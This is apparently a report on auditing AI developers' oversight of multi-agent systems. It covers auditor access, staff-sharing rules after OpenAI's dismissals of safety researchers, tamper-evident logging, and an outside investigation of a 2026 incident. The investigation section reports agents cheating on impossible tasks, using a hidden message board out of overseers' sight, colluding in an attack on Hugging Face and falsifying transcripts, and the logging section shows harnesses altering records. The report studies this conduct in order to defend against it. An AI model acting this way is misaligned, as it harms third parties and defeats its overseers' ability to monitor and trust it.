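The missing filter shows why an auditor needs more than structural and procedural documents. Suppose company policy requires all tests to pass before anyone merges code, and the written procedure makes the integrator run them. Both documents are in order, and the integrator followed them. In an interview, which counts as operational information, the engineer might admit that she no longer reads her agents' transcripts. Only technical records would show that the tester deleted a test just before the integrator ran the rest.

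Companies in other industries have documented risks and procedures without always acting on them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach but left known software weaknesses unrepaired. At Boeing, audits of 737 MAX operations found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

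However, the fourth type is too broad for inspections of agents because it groups system logs with weights. A thief who steals a gateway log can't use it to run the model. Logs do contain secrets, including customers' data and details of the company's defences, but a company that sets clearance by type could deny auditors access to logs because of the danger of weights being stolen. Logs therefore need their own column in the table of rights.

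Gomez and colleagues think companies have options between handing over everything and refusing. An auditor can work in a clean room, a closed environment where she can examine material but not take it away. The company can also limit how much she reads and for how long, and record her sessions. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research access, limited in time and volume, to the chains of thought of its models o3 and o4-mini. If a company withholds technical material even under such conditions, Gomez and colleagues recommend that its auditors offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing material affects their conclusions.

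Auditors should report directly to the board, because an auditor who reports to the head of research would be criticising the controls of the person who decides her pay. Gomez and colleagues propose a chief audit executive who draws up an audit plan for the board to approve and stays separate from the product and safety teams. A former safety researcher who joins the audit team shouldn't audit a monitor she helped design, at least until some time has passed.

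Outsiders may still see such a team as the company auditing itself. Hiring an outside firm would look more independent, but the most sensitive files might then have to leave the company, and the firm's staff would know less about how the company's systems work. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which the chief audit executive brings in specialists for particular audits and decides what each of them sees. She can keep the most sensitive files to herself and answer the specialists' questions about them, but they then have to rely on her answers, as outsiders rely on the company's.

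In other industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year, and even an urgent review takes six to eight weeks. That schedule is also a problem for inspecting agents, because their permissions may change many times between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest continuous auditing for controls that change quickly, in which software checks the records as they arrive. This would suit gateway logs and permission settings, but someone would also have to check that the software works correctly.

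These proposals are based on practice in banking and other sectors, not on results from an AI company that has tried them. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers went beyond narrow technical questions, such as whether a model has dangerous abilities, to cover the company's controls as a whole.

Boards can have real power once information reaches them. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the job of approving the framework that sets the conditions for launching models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, committee chair Zico Kolter later testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally asked for delays to models twice and had often asked for more data before a final review. It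 is harder for a committee to notice missing data and ask for it when it reads only summaries. An auditor with access to the underlying records could tell the committee what the summaries left out.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to discuss it with outsiders. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information. Two had worked with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack or on OpenAI's own inquiry into it. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

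Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, worked on that inquiry under contract to METR, and Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also told colleagues he feared METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

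Balesni had a second reason to talk to Greenblatt. Both wanted AI companies to avoid new model designs that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, since investigators would then lose much of the chain of thought. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for this, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

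On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later the company dismissed all three.

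OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. Its statement of 9 October, printed in full by The Indian Express (2026), described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond the matters in the researchers' own letter. OpenAI added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI said that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

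All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. They say they were given different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He objects that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. Both also say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak defends as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

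Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her this access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). She told the Journal that she had made the request nearly a year earlier, and that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it at once and did not share its contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. If Wang's account is right, OpenAI failed to apply least privilege, because she kept the access long after her job stopped requiring it.

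OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rule each of them broke. It also hasn't shown that any of them was The Information's source. The twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom and why this was a fireable offence.

If the disappearing messages can't be recovered, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak. Deleting them was consistent with ordinary caution and also with hiding something. Without more evidence, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct, used a technical breach to remove critics, or enforced a rule that its staff had understood differently.

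### Rules for what staff may share

Even so, the dispute reveals a gap in the clearance table, which covers who may read each type of material but not who else may hear about it. For contact with outsiders, a company also has to specify who may receive material, what they may receive, which channel to use, and who decides whether a document is free of secrets. By Balesni's account, his authorisation to speak to Greenblatt covered the recipient and the subject, but it may have left open whether he could judge for himself that his proposal contained no secrets. Korbak's role plainly required him to talk to METR, but there was disagreement about the channel, Signal.

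OpenAI calls its policies clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time. Both could be true if the written policy was strict and everyday practice was looser. An employee who followed her colleagues' practice would then breach the policy, and might not know it until somebody decided to enforce it.

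OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, The Free Press Journal reported. As in Balesni's case, the employee considered the document safe to share and the company later disagreed. A named reviewer who approves documents before they leave the company, and keeps a copy of each, would prevent many such disputes.

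Anthropic has chosen a simpler default for METR. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic employees should share information with METR's embedded staff, except for certain categories that include model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. An engineer can apply that rule without help in most conversations, but some cases are hard because explaining why a model's reasoning has become less readable may well involve its architecture. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo instead relies on a list of approved employees, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

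Uncertainty about these rules also affects what inspectors find out. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is in dispute with OpenAI, his former employer, which says that it encourages such discussion. But an engineer who has read about the dismissals may become more cautious even if she doesn't believe his account. If she knows that a group of agents writes to a folder nobody logs, an assessor with no other way of learning about it will find out only if she feels free to mention it. Whistleblower laws may protect her if she reports a danger, but she shouldn't have to rely on them when giving an assessor a routine answer.

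## What logs of many agents must record, and how to show they are intact

A company's logs are incomplete if an assessor can learn about a shared folder only from an engineer who happens to mention it. Logs need four properties before an inspector can use them to establish what a group of agents did.

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the records contain. Attribution means each entry identifies the agent that acted and the authority it acted under. Order means an inspector can tell which events came first and which calls or messages led to others. Integrity means nobody has altered or falsified the records. A log can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a company might perfectly preserve a log that omits half of the agents' messages.

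The table shows what an inspector of the coding job loses when one property is missing.

| Missing property | What the inspector has | What she can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All four transcripts, but no history of the shared notes file | Did another agent change the coder's note before the tester read it? |
| Attribution | Every action, logged under one account that all the agents share | Which agent removed the filter, and whose job was it doing? |
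| Order | Every action, without reliable times or links | Did the tester delete the test because of the note, or before the note existed? |
| Integrity | A full log that the integrator had permission to edit | Did the note always say that filtering happens elsewhere? |

Coverage is hard to measure because a log doesn't show which events are missing from it. Suppose the gateway counts 1.2 million tool calls in a day and the transcripts contain 1,188,000 of them. The transcripts then cover 99% of those calls, and the inspector can ask about the other 12,000, but she still doesn't know how many calls bypassed the gateway.

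### Why final outputs are not enough

A company could save a lot of storage by keeping only each agent's final output, but an inspector then couldn't tell how the agents had produced it. In the coding job, the merged code and the reports of success would show that the filter was gone, but several histories could have led to the same code, and each would call for a different repair. The coder might have removed the filter by mistake, and the tester then trusted the coder's note. The coordinator might have ordered the deletion of both the filter and the test to make the program faster. Or the tester might have deleted the test first because it kept failing for an unrelated reason, and the coder then mistook the filter for unused code.

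It is also possible that no agent decided to run the program without a filter. The coder decided that its own step was redundant, the tester decided that a test was obsolete, and together these decisions led to the unfiltered run. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into agent systems, therefore requires the coordinating agent's trace to identify who did each piece of work and with what authority, not just summarise the result. A summary such as "the agent decided X" doesn't show whether the agent made the decision itself or carried out someone else's.

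*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three AI models could identify the fault a single coding agent had been working on. From the final code alone, the models were right in at most 17% of runs. Given the record of the run, the output of the failing test and a list of the code changes, they were right in 74% to 91%. Some of that improvement may come from the test output, but the gap is large, and final code should reveal even less about work that several agents shared.

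Even a complete record may not identify a single agent as the cause of harm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes incomplete records from complete records in which the decisive step is hard to find. It adds that sometimes no step is decisive, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. An inspector can then attribute the harm only to the agents as a group.

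### The structure of a trace

Engineers can already follow one request through many programs using OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans. Each span is a timed step with its own identifier and, except for the first, the identifier of the parent step that led to it. A companion standard, W3C Trace Context, specifies how programs pass these identifiers to one another.

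*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) applies the format to two agents, a planner and a coder. A session identifier groups everything in the run. Below it, separate spans record each agent's step, each call to the model, and the sending and receiving of each message. Applied to the first part of the coding job, a trace of this kind could look like this:

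| Entry | Parent | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Coordinator | Receives the engineer's request |
| 2 | 1 | Coordinator | Sends the coder its job |
| 3 | 2 | Coder | Receives the job |
| 4 | 3 | Coder | Calls a tool to delete the filter; result: file saved |
| 5 | 3 | Coder | Calls a tool to write version 12 of the notes file; result: file saved |
| 6 | 1 | Coordinator | Sends the tester its job |
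| 7 | 6 | Tester | Receives the job |
| 8 | 7 | Tester | Calls a tool to read the notes file; result: the text of version 12 |
| 9 | 7 | Tester | Calls a tool to delete the filter's test; result: file deleted |

Every entry would also include the run identifier, the time and the full content of the call or message. Sending and receiving need separate entries because a message can arrive late or not at all. If the log had entry 6 but not entry 7, the inspector would know that the coordinator sent the request for tests but not whether the tester received it.

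The parent links show that the tester deleted the test while doing a job from the coordinator. They don't connect the deletion with the coder, because the coder influenced the tester through a file and never called or messaged it. The only connection is the version number in entries 5 and 8, which the company has to record deliberately. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that standard traces don't fully capture messages between agents, items in their memory or changes to outside systems.

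A shared file misled real agents in 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work side by side. Reid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and each agent that found it treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans kept telling them that it did not exist. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling every change to a shared file with who made it and on what evidence. With such a label on the notes file, the tester, and later the inspector, would have seen that the coder had no evidence for its claim about the filter.

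Agents often run on different machines whose clocks disagree slightly, so timestamps alone don't establish the order of events. Even a correct order doesn't show that one event caused the next. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) passes all events through a single recorder that numbers them. It also marks events that ran at the same time, so that an investigator doesn't mistake their order of arrival for cause and effect.

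The traces are manageable in size. In the experiments for *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a typical run produced between tens and a few hundred spans, including separate ones for the decisions of safety filters. Combining the agents' logs takes more work. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. This is much easier if every agent passes on the same run identifier.

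### Recording whose authority an agent used

The parent links in a trace show what led to an action, but they don't always show who authorised it. Suppose a second engineer had asked the same coder to clear out unused code that morning. The log shows that the coder deleted the filter at 10:04, but unless the entries name the job, it doesn't show which engineer's request the coder was carrying out.

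Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a log's entries don't identify the delegation, the grant of authority under which an agent acted. If there were at least two delegations, at least two ways of dividing the actions between them would produce the same log, and no later analysis could distinguish them. The proof is short and its conclusion follows almost directly from its premise, but it shows that the company must record the authority when the agent acts.

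Mishra and Sharad of Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, propose a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to every tool call. A run identifier can't replace it, because one job may take several runs if agents retry it, and helpers may start separate runs on other systems. Besides attaching the delegation identifier, the company deploying the agents must record which delegation created which, so that an inspector can trace the tester's authority back through the coordinator to the engineer. It must also control who may issue the identifiers and be able to distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose identifier is missing.

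The agents need identifiers too. Reid and colleagues recommend one for each running instance, because otherwise two copies of the same coding agent would look identical in the log. They also recommend linking each instance to a named person who is accountable for it. Shared accounts defeat both measures. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an email system shows four messages from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. A person might have used the same account, so the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth.

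*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring progress by the fraction of actions for which an inspector can recover the full chain of responsibility. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has each agent sign its delegations with a cryptographic key and link each one to the task it came from, so that a third party can rebuild the chain. The signatures stop one agent from posing as another, as long as agents can't access each other's keys.

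Common standards are being developed. The developers of OpenTelemetry have added conventions for recording every agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span with standard names for its contents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working draft on agent identity and authorisation. Zhao points out that the seven minimum audit fields in the September 2026 draft include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the coder called a deletion tool, without recording what it deleted. An international and a European standard on AI logging were also close to completion that month.

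### Hash chains

Even if a company's logs have good coverage, attribution and order, an inspector needs some assurance that they are the logs the company originally wrote. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since Haber and Stornetta's research on timestamping documents, which is where *NovaFabric* (2026) begins its short history of the subject.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

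A hash chain includes the previous fingerprint in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function, hᵢ is the new fingerprint and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Suppose the first record is the coder's deletion of the filter, the second is its note and the third is the tester's deletion of the test. The logging software computes h₁ from h₀ and the first record, h₂ from h₁ and the second, and h₃ from h₂ and the third.

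If somebody later changes the wording of the note, h₂ no longer matches. Since h₃ depends on h₂, h₃ and every later fingerprint also fail to match. Deleting a record or swapping two records has the same effect.

However, a person who controls the whole log can change the note and then recompute every fingerprint after it, so that the new chain is consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, uses a hash chain and acknowledges that such a rewrite is detectable only against a fingerprint stored elsewhere. The company therefore has to regularly give its latest fingerprint to somebody it doesn't control. If an assessor received h₃ in September and the company changes the note in October, she will notice when she checks the log.

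### Merkle trees

The chain is inconvenient for checking a single record. To connect the coder's note to a fingerprint from the end of the month, an assessor would need every record in between, or at least the hash of each one. A Merkle tree requires far fewer hashes.

For a log of four records, the software hashes each record to get a, b, c and d, then hashes these in pairs to get ab = H(a || b) and cd = H(c || d). It hashes those two results together to get the root, H(ab || cd), a single fingerprint for all four records, which the company publishes. To show later that the second record was among the four, the company gives the assessor that record along with a and cd. She hashes the record to get b, hashes a and b together to get ab, hashes ab and cd together, and compares the result with the published root.

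She needs one extra hash for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 records and 21 hold 2,097,152, so a proof for a log of 1.2 million entries needs 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a billion entries, it needs only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The hashes don't reveal the contents of other entries, so the company can prove that one record is genuine without disclosing the rest of the log.

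Merkle trees are an established technology. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, uses them to protect billions of the certificates that browsers rely on to identify websites. Such logs also support consistency proofs, which show that a new root covers everything under an old one, plus additions. If a company showed its auditors one history and a regulator another, the auditors and the regulator could discover this by comparing roots.

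Bindschaedler and colleagues combine both structures in a recorder for agents. It chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over each batch and links each batch's root to the one before, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap. In tests on synthetic workloads, the recorder detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to present two histories, without false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each event. A billion events a month would therefore add about 512 gigabytes of storage each month, which is not much for a company that trains frontier models.

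Their recorder publishes its roots on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 for 100,000 events. They acknowledge that a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A developer with a named assessor could just send her the root every few minutes.

### What an intact log can still leave out

A match with a published root shows that a record hasn't changed since the company published that root. It doesn't show that the record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything that happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. They also can't vouch for entries written after an attacker takes control of the machine.

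Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and then made its harness falsify that record. The harness is the software that runs an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its transcript. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times because the harness had computed the fingerprints from the false records.

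Records can be misleading without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues also ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, without changing it. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, replies rejected for this or one other reason left gaps in the records of 19, with no sign that anything was missing. Agents can also falsify records. Greenblatt reports false entries, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators evaluated after the Hugging Face attack.

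The remedy is a second record, made by a system that the agents and their harness can't reach. Dai and colleagues put one recorder between the harness and the model to log every request and reply. Another recorder logged every program the agent started and every file it changed. They compared this second record with the harness's own. Anything found only in the second record had been omitted by the harness, and anything found only in the harness's record had been invented or changed.

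On the 28 falsified runs, the comparison found every falsehood. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules of comparison before they had any of the records. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and did not wrongly report invented or changed text in any of 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of those 84, but these were calls that SWE-agent itself had dropped.

Recording at both points matters because the harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, it changed a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the transcript, so the log of the model's traffic also showed a pass. The other recorder had logged the failure code that the test program returned, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

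These results come from single agents on tasks of seven minutes or less, and some gaps remained. For example, the second record lacked the text of a run's last tool result because the harness never sends that text back to the model. For the coding job, the company would also need an outside record of the shared folder, because the note passed through it.

Few agent developers provide anything similar. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They examined only frameworks whose code they could read, so a company's private platform may do better.

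An independent record is harder to get inside an AI company than it was in this study. Whoever runs the second recorder could alter its records, so Dai and colleagues compared them with the copies that the model's provider kept. All 708 model calls matched exactly. But a developer that runs its own model internally is also the provider, so there is no outside copy to compare against.

The nearest substitute is to have separate teams run the agents and the second recorder, with both teams sending their roots to the assessor at short intervals. Anyone who wanted to hide an action would then have to falsify both records consistently within minutes. That is much harder than editing a file months later, though a company whose management was determined to deceive could still do it. Some actions also leave traces outside the company. For example, if an agent connects to another organisation's server,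 that server may keep its own log.

Zhao recommends that companies name a second log writer for every type of action with serious consequences, and compare the two records routinely instead of waiting for an incident. Routine comparison would also catch accidental faults like SWE-agent's while engineers can still repair them.

### How long to keep the records

The company in the example might not discover for months that it trained a model on personal data, and every record that explains the missing filter must still exist then. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an investigation across several agents needs all the intermediate logs to remain available, consistent and searchable. Records that make sense only together therefore need the same retention period. If the company keeps transcripts for a year but the history of shared files for 30 days, then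 after a month it still has the four transcripts but cannot confirm which version of the note the tester read.

Companies also need to preserve things that change but that nobody treats as records, such as permission settings, the agents' stored memory and the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. An inspector could then tell whether the model or settings have changed since.

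When records disappear, the inspector shouldn't assume either a violation or compliance. In Zhao's case, a storage migration destroys an hour of authorisation records, and the auditor can find no approval for one email. The approval may never have existed, or the migration may have deleted it. Zhao would have the auditor report that the question is undecidable and treat the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping, because otherwise a company could benefit from losing inconvenient logs.

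Long retention costs less than one might expect. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the second record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The version they stored was 2.78 times the size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the recorder kept each copy. Privacy and security are more serious objections to long retention.

### Privacy and the risk of the log store

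Transcripts contain whatever the agents read. If the coder printed a few training records while testing its new program, the log now holds personal data that the filter was supposed to remove. A company seems unable to delete such entries without breaking its hash chain, but it builds up a large store of private data if it keeps them.

Encryption resolves much of this conflict. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain from hashes of the sensitive text and stores the encrypted text separately. When the retention period ends, it erases the text, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the erasure, so the chain remains verifiable. Somebody could still guess a short or predictable text, such as a name, and confirm the guess by hashing it. To prevent this, a system must add a random number to the text before hashing and erase that number along with the text.

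However, erasure removes the content an inspector needs. Afterwards, the company could prove that the coder wrote a note at 10:05, but not what the note said. The company should therefore suspend erasure for any run under investigation, and someone outside the team that ran the agents should have the power to order this.

Encryption can also limit what an auditor sees. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, every event has its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can read only those events. She can confirm that they are genuine, but she also needs some say in which events she receives. The recorder leaves the time and tool name unencrypted, which would let her request every deletion between 10:00 and 11:00 instead of accepting the company's selection. The protection weakens if a court orders the company to hand over a batch's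 key, which opens every event in the batch.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave chains of thought out of their recorder because the format varies between models, the text raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a model's provider may forbid customers to log it. The last reason doesn't apply to a developer using its own model. Such a developer could address the privacy and intellectual property concerns by encrypting the reasoning and including its fingerprint in the Merkle tree. Someone with the right clearance who was later shown the text could then check that nobody had rewritten it.

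A central log store is also an attractive target, because one break-in could expose the work of every team. Keeping separate logs for each team would reduce the damage but make it harder to follow a job from one team's agents to another's. A better option is to keep the encrypted entries in a central store run by one team, while another team holds the keys and the assessor keeps the roots. A thief would then have to break into two systems to read the entries, and if an insider rewrote an old entry, the assessor could find that it no longer matched the roots. The roots reveal nothing about the contents, but a company that publishes one for every hundred events reveals how busy its agents are, which it can avoid by publishing at fixed times.

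Agents should be able to send entries to the log store but not read, change or delete them, and they should have no outside connection that bypasses the recorder. Dai and colleagues enforced this last restriction in 84 runs by closing every network connection except the one through their recorder, and no agent got around it. This is harder on an internal platform, because agents that maintain the company's code may also be working on the logging software. Changes to that software should therefore need approval from a person on another team.

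## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. Although OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, some discovered that an internal service for installing software let them leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, breaking into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

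Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then tried to establish what the agents had done and why. They worked from records that were not designed for such an inquiry and that some of the agents had tried to tamper with. OpenAI decided which records the investigators saw and what they could publish.

### What METR proposed and what OpenAI agreed to

On 28 July, METR had published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. Propensities are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. Two months earlier, a METR report had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR now wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause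 investigations*. Independent researchers would lead or at least review the investigations.

METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wanted them to look for causes. If a training run had rewarded the behaviour, for example, investigators should ask whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

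The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for a much smaller inquiry.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, but not of the model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Eventually about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, most with small gaps |
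| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the causes in training were out of scope |
| If possible, remove parts of the training data and observe the effect | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits |

METR had allowed for narrower first investigations that could give the public basic facts sooner, and this was one of them. Six of its seven questions closely resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

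OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that an agent first gained administrator rights over the software service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the 13 July date, but the investigators had no authority to check the 26 June date. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Greenblatt's summary gives 7 to 13 July as the period in scope.

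These dates left out the beginning and end of the agents' activity. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, places the start of their work a week before OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI first described the message boards publicly in that talk, so outsiders had no public account of what the dates excluded when the two sides agreed on them.

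METR took no payment, as is its usual policy. It could afford this partly because donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months for work that includes investigating incidents. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. The investigators needed the models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although it was one of the two models under investigation.

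The investigators' rate limit on that model also mattered. OpenAI first allowed them 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one pass through 1,300 of them would take about two and three-quarter hours at the first rate and 16 minutes at the last. The investigators made twelve passes through the full set, looking for a different behaviour each time. With six days available, the lower rate would have limited the questions they could ask.

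The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request each set of records and rely on OpenAI to extract it. They also couldn't use the main model, a research prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just helped break into another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't run experiments. They could read an agent's stated reason for joining the attack, but they couldn't change the situation slightly and see whether it would still join.

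The investigators had less than black-box access to the main model, but they also had extensive deployment records and raw reasoning. This access was suited to establishing what the agents did in July, but not to predicting what such agents might do in the future.

### How more transcripts changed the findings

OpenAI and METR had planned a single two-day visit. The second and third visits took place because the investigators kept reporting that their records were incomplete.

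| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could work out | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | A partial account of the attack | Confidence in any conclusion |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The main types of message, approximate times, and how agents reasoned about the rules they were breaking | Most of the activity related to the attack, and a clear view of how sophisticated the coordination was |
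| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote and read which messages, and the order of events in the agents' larger projects | Small parts of many transcripts |

OpenAI selected the first transcripts itself. It said it had searched for signs of the steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet addresses or of the weaknesses the agents had used. Such a search is a sensible way to find intruders quickly, but it relies on what the company already knows about the attack, so it can miss an agent that organised the break-in without carrying out any of those steps.

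The investigators began with about 150,000 pieced-together entries from the message board, and received a full copy of some 1.2 million late on the last day of the first visit. Most of the entries were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The investigators eventually identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed list of further records that would make them more confident they had seen everything relevant. They offered to continue without these records if they could state the limits clearly. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the material.

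On their second visit, the investigators found evidence of how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six.

Fifteen messages is a small sample, so OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000. It narrowed these to about 300 that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of those to a writer in the set the investigators had studied. Allowing for writers that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%, which meant the investigators had been missing about 70% of the activity. OpenAI sent them this result on 12 August and invited them back to examine a more complete set.

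For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule, similar to one the investigators had proposed. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the board's location followed by the two letters that began agents' messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together came to about 1,300. The new rule selected agents by where they had communicated, so nobody had to decide in advance which conduct was suspicious.

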